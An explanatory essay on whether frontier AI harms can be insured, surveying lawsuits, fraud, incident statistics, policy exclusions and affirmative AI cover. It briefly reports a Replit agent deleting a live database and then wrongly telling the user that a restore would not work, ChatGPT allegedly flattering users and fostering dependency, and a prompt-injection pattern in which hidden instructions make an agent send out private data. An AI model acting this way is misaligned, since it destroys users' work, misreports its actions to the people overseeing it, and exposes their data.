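On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's web page ruled this out. Air Canada later argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the airline had already admitted the error and noted it for correction.

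Moffatt v. Air Canada is probably the most cited AI liability case, but it may not involve frontier AI. The chatbot conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which was certainly frontier AI, deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those under development, which addresses the cause directly.

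Wolf River Electric claims much larger losses. Google's AI search feature had shown users a statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company, and customers cancelled, including one with a $150,000 contract. According to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River wrote in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. By June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The later estimate may cover a longer period, and Google could pay either sum. But an insurer that had set money aside based on the March letter would have needed at least four times as much by June.

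PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts this among at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States within two years. Google has lost early rulings in two other disputes. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court also held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The judges rejected the defence that users could check the links themselves, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle, and Google said it would appeal. But OpenAI won the *Walters* case in 2025. Courts have had little trouble identifying the company behind a false statement, but they don't always hold it liable.

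### Payment fraud

Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million to the fraudsters (Fortune, 2024). One company lost a known sum, and the loss did not grow after the transfers ended.

A theft like this usually fails the test of a traceable cause, because investigators may follow the money without learning which software the thieves used. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that people with very little technical skill can freely get tools for copying a voice or a video. When the software is unknown, the victim has no developer to sue, and liability law puts no pressure on its maker. First-party insurance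 can still work, because the insurer only needs to know that the theft happened and that the policy covers it.

The FBI began tracking AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, and business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments, for only $30 million, not much more than Arup alone had lost the year before. Victims also recover some of the money. In 2025 the centre's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers of all kinds and succeeded with 58% of it.

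So far, AI-assisted fraud fits the view that most frontier AI harms are locally bounded and insurable fairly well. There are thousands of separate victims, most losses are moderate, and banks can interrupt a theft without knowing anything about the model that wrote the email. But insurance is a weak deterrent here, because neither the thief nor the developer pays the premium.

### Deaths, and the states' suits against OpenAI

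Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16, after conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI over features they describe as "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", according to EconoFact. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

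A single such case has one victim and damages that a large AI company can pay. The conversation logs show which system was involved but not whether the person would have lived without it, and the company has every reason to dispute that point. The lost-chance awards that Herbosch borrows from malpractice law might suit this uncertainty, if courts were willing to estimate the chance that the person would have lived.

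The harder problem is that the plaintiffs blame the way the company designed the product for everyone. If they are right, the deaths are a series with a common cause, which may continue until the company finds a fix that works. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and by then the update had already reached them.)

Eight states made a broader version of this allegation on 14 October 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share counsel and contain large identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer, that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages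 users to harm themselves or others, and that the company misled consumers about all this. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown. OpenAI replies that it has parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections.

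If the allegations are true, the harm fails the test of limited victims because it extends to anyone in those states who relied on the company's assurances. Nobody could list those people or calculate what each one lost. Consumer protection law often lets a state seek penalties without that information, which makes the suits easier to bring and the penalties harder to predict.

The precedent for the eight states' suit against OpenAI is litigation over the effects of Meta's social networks on young people, but reports of the amounts involved differ. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that states won $942 million. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, reports a $16.7 billion settlement and says OpenAI could go bankrupt. The two figures may describe different proceedings.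 Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, so more governments may sue.

### The copyright settlement and who paid it

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement also involved a great many victims, the writers and publishers of roughly 500,000 books, but it passes the four tests more easily than the states' suits. The parties could list the books, the cause was the company's own downloading of pirated copies, and a payment of about $3,000 per book settled the claim. Anthropic had raised $32 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so it could afford to pay.

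The case is awkward evidence about AI harm, though, because the harm came from how the company gathered its training material, not from anything a model did to a user. The company also chose to download the books, so the loss, even if bounded, fits poorly with the textbook conditions of insurability, which require losses to be accidental.

Outsiders know only roughly who paid the settlement. In May 2026 EconoFact reported that it was still unclear how much Anthropic was paying itself. Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. If Anthropic had held a policy that size and collected all of it, the company would still have owed four-fifths of the settlement. The harm counts as bounded mainly because Anthropic had raised so much money from investors.

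### How often frontier AI goes wrong

Seven well-known cases can't show how often such cases occur, and the available counts depend heavily on what they include. Trout and colleagues searched the George Washington University Database of AI Litigation, which held 411 distinct cases after they removed duplicates. They found 217 that involved generative AI or AI agents, 173 of them filed between 2023 and 2025. The search covered copyright suits over training data but left out self-driving cars and hiring algorithms unless a generative model was involved. They also cite about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024. That count must use a much wider definition or a more complete search.

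Lawsuits and incidents would probably increase as more people use AI, even if the technology were becoming safer. Car safety analysts adjust for use by dividing deaths by miles driven, and Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for frontier AI. The calculation comes from their report's lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works in AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in whether insurers consider these risks manageable.

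The company's incident index is the average of four series:

- generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news stories;
- OpenAI's content-moderation notices and actions under European law, together with its reports to an American child-protection centre;
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre;
- the lawsuits from the George Washington University database.

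The usage index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Spending gets double weight to balance the consumer measures. Each series that has figures for 2023 is set to 1 in that year, so the indices measure growth and can't give an absolute rate of failure.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.26, growing about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage was 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

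The company then repeated the calculation with one series left out, and the ratio for 2025 stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. With two series left out, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception omits the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the AI companies' own disclosures, which have very little data for 2023.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. Three annual figures can't establish a trend statistically. The incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and claims that no court has tested. Journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news, and companies find more violations when they spend more on looking for them. The usage figures mostly describe consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses. They conclude that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but that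 this doesn't show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

Their only comparison within a single company gives a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had become better at detecting violations, which would hide a larger fall, and they may be right. But the 80% figure overstates the fall, because news coverage of chatbot failures doesn't grow 25-fold when business spending on AI models does. The rate of incidents has probably fallen, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

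### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Claims can rise even when the incident rate falls. An insurer whose customers' usage had grown in line with the index would have faced nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to depend on how much a customer uses AI, as well as on its revenue or number of employees. The company's partners have told them that usage tends to jump when a business moves from a pilot to everyday operation, which could easily happen halfway through a policy.

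The largest single losses also appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues trace them from Air Canada's refund in 2022 to Wolf River's tens of millions in 2025, and then to the wrongful-death suits. The rise would be steeper if they included the copyright cases.

Suppose a given amount of usage produced 100 incidents in 2023 at $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million. After an 80% fall in the incident rate, the same usage would produce 20 incidents in 2025. If 19 of them still cost $10,000 each and the other cost $1 million, the total would be $1.19 million, so the technology would be more expensive to insure even though incidents were one-fifth as frequent.

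The evidence for rising severity is thin, however. Air Canada's chatbot may belong to an older kind of technology, and Wolf River's figure is a plaintiff's estimate. The largest loss on record also tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the typical incident is no more dangerous. If 1 incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million, a year with 100 incidents has about a 10% chance of including one that large, and a year with 377 has about a 31% chance. The way people now use AI seems a better reason to expect larger losses than this short list of cases. They consult chatbots about their health and give agents access to live databases, so a mistake can do more damage than it could when chatbots mostly answered questions about fares.

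### What a measurable AI risk looks like

Waymo's driverless taxis are an AI product that has driven enough miles for an insurer to price the risk. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

A rough calculation shows why the mileage matters. If human drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 810 over that distance. An 82% reduction leaves about 146. If crashes are independent, that count would typically vary by about 12, or 8%, by chance, so an insurer could estimate the crash rate quite closely. Over only a million miles, the chance of seeing no crashes would be more than half, and the insurer could conclude very little.

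Waymo's system does one job, and a mile of city driving in one month is much like a mile in the next. ChatGPT users might ask for a recipe or for advice about chest pain, so an insurer can learn less from a billion messages than it might expect from their number. Businesses that use a general-purpose model for one narrow task, such as answering questions about refunds, are closer to Waymo's position. They could count conversations as Waymo counts miles, as long as the supplier didn't keep changing the model.

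Even for cars, a good estimate of how often crashes happen isn't enough to predict what they will cost. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. Spread over 146 injury crashes, one award of that size would add more than $1.6 million to the average cost per crash.

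### Failures that nobody records

The Replit deletion became public because Lemkin posted about it. A bank whose agent deleted data would have good reason to restore it and keep quiet. Trout and colleagues say nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, because disclosure hurts a company's reputation. They also expect journalists to lose interest as such failures become routine, and suspect that under-reporting skews the record far more than extra attention does.

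Fraud victims may not know that AI was involved, and the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. Investment frauds with that label made up about 7% of all reported investment-fraud losses. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of ongoing cryptocurrency fraud, and 78% of them didn't even know they were being defrauded, according to PPC Land.

The Consumer Federation of America has tried to estimate the losses that people don't report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate of $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, which suggests that the federation applied the same multiplier to both. If so, the AI figure accounts for victims who never complained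 but still leaves out those who complained without realising that AI was involved.

Settlements hide the size of losses. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers, but didn't disclose the terms. A litigation database can count such cases but can't show how much they cost. The insurers that pay towards settlements know more, and could pool their files as the anaesthesia insurers did. Trout and colleagues say that American antitrust law has exceptions that let insurers share loss data, but that insurers don't always use them. They also want governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and to run an anonymous reporting system for less severe ones, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

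The missing incidents probably include far more small failures than large ones, because a company can hide a deleted database more easily than a blackout. A complete record would therefore strengthen the claim that most incidents are small. It might also contain more near misses, such as an agent that a technician stopped just in time. Those would support the other side of the dispute, because they are the closest thing to evidence about disasters that haven't happened.

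Some harms would go unrecorded even if every company disclosed everything. Moffatt spent $125 in fees and waited 15 months to recover $650.88. Few people would go to that trouble over $20. If a chatbot's wrong answer cost a million people $20 each, the total would be close to what Wolf River said it lost in 2024, but there might be no lawsuit unless a lawyer noticed the pattern and brought a class action. Some of the customers who left Wolf River may have hired a worse installer because of what Google told them, but would struggle to prove it. An insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim, so losses like these don't affect its premiums, and the companies that cause them have little financial reason to stop.

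## What insurers cover, cap and exclude

Insurers risk their own capital on estimates of how often AI will go wrong and how much it will cost, so what they cover, cap and exclude is evidence about which AI risks can be priced. But an insurer may exclude a risk because nobody can estimate it, because customers won't pay the premium it would require, or because the insurer would rather sell cover for it separately, and the wording can look the same in each case.

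Until recently, most insurers had not decided whether to cover AI losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary liability and cyber policies covered these losses because they did not exclude them. Insurers call this silent coverage, and few of them charge for it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, quotes a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". It also cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI policies, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent.

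Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 small-business policies at $5,000 each and keeps 5% of the premiums, or $25 million, as profit. If one policyholder in 2,000 makes an AI claim, and those claims average $500,000, the insurer pays out $25 million on 50 claims, which wipes out its profit. Charging every customer another $250 would cover the claims, but the insurer could set that price only if it knew both their frequency and their average cost. For an insurer that knows neither, the cheapest protection is to exclude AI from the policy.

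### The standard exclusions

Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits one of several listed wrongs, such as libel, which insurers group together as "personal and advertising injury". In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional attachments for generative AI. The trade magazine Insurance Journal published Verisk's description of the coverage each one removes. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

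| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | A claim it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A death that a family blames on a company's chatbot |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A false statement about a competitor in AI-written advertising |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | An injury from a machine that runs faulty AI-written code |

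ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. ChatGPT clearly fits. Lyons also describes a badly calibrated vision system that lets a whole run of defective products leave a factory, but it is less clear that sorting parts into good and bad counts as creating "responses". The phrase "arising out of" is more open to dispute. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft one page of a safety manual and a customer later got hurt, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

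CG 40 47 could remove a company's general liability cover for a wrongful-death suit like the one Adam Raine's parents brought, or a defamation suit like Wolf River's. It would not have affected Air Canada, because general liability insurance doesn't normally pay for a wrongly promised discount. It probably wouldn't have affected Replit either, because ISO had begun removing electronic data from these policies' cover in the 2000s. Losses like those in the Air Canada and Replit cases would be covered, if at all, by professional, technology or cyber policies.

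Some insurers have written much wider exclusions for those other policies. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and to directors-and-officers insurance, which covers executives sued over how they run a company. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, the policyholder's AI procedures, and failure to notice that a third party's material came from AI. CSIS points out that because the wording extends to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, a plaintiff would only have to assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. An accounting firm could lose cover for an ordinary mistake because the client's lawyer alleged, on a guess, that AI had made it.

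### Approval and adoption

American insurers usually need a state regulator's permission to change the wording of standard policies. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS, which cites that figure, adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine.

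The 80% figure counts requests, and an approved request may never change a policy. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time, but says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Approval also doesn't mean that commissioners consider AI uninsurable, because they check that insurers stay solvent and treat customers fairly, and generally don't tell them which risks to take.

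Nobody seems to have published a count of the policies that now carry these forms. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects most lines of insurance to adopt some version quickly. But McMullin also says that businesses use AI in almost everything they do, so an insurer with a sweeping exclusion may lose customers to one without it, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra and keep the risk. Lam argues that exclusions can keep insurance available, because an underwriter who can't remove an unknown risk from a policy may refuse the customer altogether.

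An insurer can also cover AI losses but set a sublimit, which caps the payout for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. CSIS reports that insurers are doing this in cyber and errors-and-omissions policies. A company with $10 million of cyber cover and a $250,000 AI sublimit could truthfully tell customers that it has insurance for AI losses, but still have to pay 95% of a $5 million AI loss itself.

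In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting further exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as producing text. Older policy wording can also exclude these systems unintentionally. After an AI agent broke into a company's systems that month, a review with input from about 700 chief information security officers urged them to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or a contractor may not cover what an AI agent does.

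### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative coverage. Several of these policies come from managing general agents, which design and sell insurance backed by other companies' capital.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the oldest of these products and has the clearest trigger. A company that sells an AI tool agrees with Munich Re on a performance measure and a minimum level. The company guarantees that level to its customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Suppose a tool that inspects machine parts is guaranteed to catch 95% of defects. If it catches only 91%, the customers receive the agreed compensation, and nobody has to prove negligence or wait for a court. Premiums rise with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports let Munich Re see early if several tools start to underperform together.

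Other policies look more like ordinary liability insurance. The main differences are in what triggers them and whom they leave out:

| Policy | What it responds to | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Measured performance below an agreed level | A limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
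| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents, including false output, infringement and leaked data | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI, if the claim arrives during the policy period | Aimed at medium and large companies |
| AXA XL endorsement to cyber policies | Poisoned training data, infringement, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies building or deploying their own models |
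| Coalition deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Stolen money falls under separate crime cover |

Most businesses use a model that someone else built, but AXA XL's endorsement excludes companies that merely use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that underwriters can check training data and testing when a customer controls the model, but not when the customer rents it. Coalition's endorsement might have paid for Arup's response to the deepfake video call, but recovering the $25.6 million would still have depended on Arup's crime policy. Insurers disagree about whether an AI-generated message counts as the "direct" communication that some crime policies require.

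A $50 million limit would have covered most of the well-known cases so far, but Wolf River's lower estimate of its damages in June 2025 was already more than twice that. Large buyers can sometimes combine policies from several insurers to get a higher limit. Insurers are also reaching smaller customers. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, and the specialist insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June. Insurers therefore consider some AI losses priceable, at least up to amounts they could afford to pay if their estimates were wrong.

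### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

The most systematic survey of this market is the 2026 study by Leung and colleagues. It covers 26 products and 55 threats, which gives 1,430 combinations. Fourteen of the products expressly cover AI, six are older types of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are sets of exclusions. Three people coded every combination separately, using AI models to help find sources. They then discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still couldn't agree. A single report in the trade press was not enough to count a threat as covered or excluded.

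They found that insurers had taken some visible position on 461 combinations, and coded 243 of these (52.7%) as expressly covered, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. In the other 969, the product was unrelated to the threat or the public evidence was too thin to classify.

Those percentages describe a catalogue that contains more than twice as many AI policies as exclusions. Each product also counts equally, so a specialist policy with a $25 million limit carries the same weight as an ISO form that any American insurer can attach to its policies. Four products (from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo) account for 137 of the 243 covered combinations, largely because they advertise cover for broad categories such as "AI agent failure". Leung and colleagues count ISO's general liability forms as excluding only the three threats that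 the published wording captures directly, but warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

Another grid, which the Geneva Association adapted from the broker Aon, shows much less coverage. It compares 14 categories of AI risk with the eight main types of corporate insurance. According to CSIS, it marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. Some of those 90 exclusions probably have little to do with AI, since employment policies, for example, aren't meant to cover patent disputes. The two grids are compatible if ordinary policies don't cover most AI losses and a few specialist policies offer to cover them. The individual products also suggest this pattern.

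Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Threats they name as examples | How they explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly insured | Seven: false output, copyright infringement, leaked sensitive data, model drift, poisoned data, evasion of AI checks, bias | Largely meets the conditions of insurability |
| Silent | Four, including employees' unauthorised use of AI and attacks that run up computing bills | Hard to assess, and sometimes deliberate |
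| Excluded | Depends on the form: Berkley's exclusion captures 39 threats and one for architects and engineers 33 | Often a choice by particular insurers |
| Outside conventional insurance | Three: a dangerous system design, false claims about AI, reliance on a few models | A different obstacle in each case |

(Model drift means that a system becomes less accurate as the world moves away from its training data.)

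The third tier is the most useful for judging whether AI risk is uninsurable. Leung and colleagues note that other insurers already cover many of its threats. For example, an architect's insurer may refuse to pay for errors in AI-generated drawings, while a specialist advertises cover for AI errors generally. Such a refusal reflects what the architect's insurer wants to sell or has the staff to assess.

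The fourth tier mixes several problems, which Leung and colleagues treat separately. One is a dangerous design that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send out the data. The obvious remedy is to remove one of those abilities, and an insurer could make that a condition of cover. False claims about AI, or "AI-washing", are deliberate, and insurers have never wanted to pay for deliberate misrepresentation. Only the reliance on a few models is a new problem for insurers, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. None of the 26 products covers the combined loss.

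*Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by Leung and colleagues, compares the cover on sale with recorded harm by matching the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three expressly cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. But it is also easy to measure and write into a contract, and insurers may be choosing the risks they can define over the ones that hurt customers most often.

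Loss records would be better evidence than advertised cover, but none of the AI insurance products in the study has published claims records. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had been selling AI cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. An insurer can underprice a risk for that long without noticing, particularly if the expensive claims go to court.

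### What the developers carry

The companies that build frontier models have more to lose than most of their customers, and their insurance is small compared with their exposure. The $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover of emerging AI risks comes from a *Financial Times* report that relied on unnamed people who knew the policy. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, one of them put the amount much lower, though all agreed that it fell far short of the company's possible losses. Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion, 200 times the higher figure. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

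OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. BP had one before *Deepwater Horizon*. A captive can bring in outside money by buying reinsurance. Without reinsurance, the developer has only moved some of its own money into a subsidiary, and victims are no better protected.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer comparable terms. A company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a model's error could recover at most $100,000. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to defend customers against infringement claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits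 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities. The liability caps bind only customers, so they don't protect a developer against claims from a stranger whom its model defames. Customers would need their own insurance for losses above the cap, which AXA XL's endorsement would not provide.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before selling shares to the public. The risks it lists include a severe AI-related incident that harms customers and the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its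 insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

This is in a sense a concession that the worst AI harms are uninsurable, but lawyers write the risk factors in such filings to limit legal exposure. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about, so the safest course is to mention everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The insurance passage, as these outlets report it, gives no probability or dollar amount. The company could truthfully write that insurers "may" lack capacity even if it thought such an incident extremely unlikely.

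A company selling shares also has a reason to sound safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate but thinks this one considerably plays down the danger of AI. Lawyers' caution and the optimism of those selling the shares push the wording in opposite directions, and an outsider can't tell which had more influence on a given sentence. Anthropic's account of past events is firmer evidence. According to Sellers, the company's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising.

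For losses in the billions, the developer's own money now matters far more than its insurance. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about twice what *Deepwater Horizon* cost BP and well above the $50 billion threshold for a societal-scale loss. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. Cash that a company plans to spend is a poor substitute for insurance, and another developer that causes a disaster may have less.

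### Uninsurable, or new?

Insurers may be retreating from AI because they have found that they can't price the risk, or because they are moving it out of old policies to sell coverage for it separately.

The Geneva Association's assessment supports the first. According to CSIS, the assessment found that generative AI failed three of Berliner's nine criteria, including those on the largest possible loss and on what the insurer can find out about the customer. It put five more under strain and met only one. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI in 2025 and warned that their answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models, because developers restricted access to some of them and public benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished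 between models.

CSIS adds that losses from AI have ranged from a few hundred dollars in the Air Canada case to $1.5 billion in Anthropic's, which leaves insurers with no stable average. It wrongly attributes that range to a single kind of failure, systems that confidently generate false content. The Arup fraud was theft by deepfake, and Anthropic's settlement was about pirated books. An insurer would price those separately from chatbot errors, and losses within each category would vary less. Still, the gap between Air Canada and Wolf River suggests that chatbot errors alone would be hard to average.

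The second explanation relies on the history of cyber insurance. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO added exclusions for digital losses to general liability policies, and specialist insurers sold the missing cover. These insurers learned from large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017, and annual premiums for separate cyber policies in the United States grew to several billion dollars. Silent coverage, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes cyber losses, lasted longer in property insurance. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's market began requiring policies to do one or the other.

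The transition was expensive. Semafor notes that insurers took massive losses in the 2010s because they had so little history to price from, and then raised premiums, narrowed cover and adopted better risk models. EconoFact adds that judging a customer's cyber risk can require specialist knowledge and intrusive access to its systems. Insurers eventually built a large market anyway, which shows that a shortage of data and expertise need not be permanent. (Whether cyber insurance also made companies more secure is a separate and much more doubtful matter.)

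The strongest evidence for this second explanation is that some insurers are seeking to exclude AI risks while also helping to cover them, which they would have no reason to do if they thought all AI risk was impossible to price. Chubb and Tokio Marine have filed for AI exclusions. But Chubb also helped found an insurance programme for Google Cloud customers that added AI cover in 2025, and a Tokio Marine subsidiary sells cover for intellectual-property claims involving AI.

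Customers also want the cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found that more than 90% said they needed insurance for AI risks. More than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. That may not be enough, though. Covering a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss costs about $10,260 in a large pool, before expenses, so a 10% increase would pay for it only if a company's premiums were already more than $100,000.

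Both explanations are probably right, but about different losses. Insurers are treating false output, infringement and leaked data much as they treated cyber risk in its early years, excluding them from old policies and covering them in new ones, in small amounts and without much data. But even specialist insurers have not taken on the combined loss from a failure at a major model provider. Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent for that loss, because CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that conventional software can also fail everywhere at once, but not that insurers could absorb a much larger loss. Insurers also have less time to adapt. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and hacking techniques, though they changed quickly, did not change as much as AI, which becomes a different product every few months.

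The January 2027 renewals should be informative, because many companies' annual policies restart then and the ISO forms will have been available for a year. If insurers attach the exclusions widely and the same customers can buy the missing cover elsewhere, with limits that rise over time, AI insurance is following the course of cyber insurance. Published claims histories would strengthen that conclusion, especially if premiums for well-tested systems began to fall. Leung and colleagues expect silent coverage to shrink as exclusions and AI insurance policies spread.

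The pessimistic explanation would become more plausible if specialist insurers cut their limits or left the market after their first bad year, or if exclusions began to appear in the AI policies themselves. Leung and colleagues expect early signs of trouble with shared models to include special sublimits for failures at a provider and exclusions that name such failures. They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a provider caused losses at many companies without disrupting the insurance market much. For the developers, a useful test is whether OpenAI or Anthropic can buy several billion dollars of cover from outside insurers, as large companies already can for their property. Growth in premiums alone would not show that insurers will cover larger losses, because they could sell a hundred times as many $25 million policies without covering any customer's losses above $25 million.

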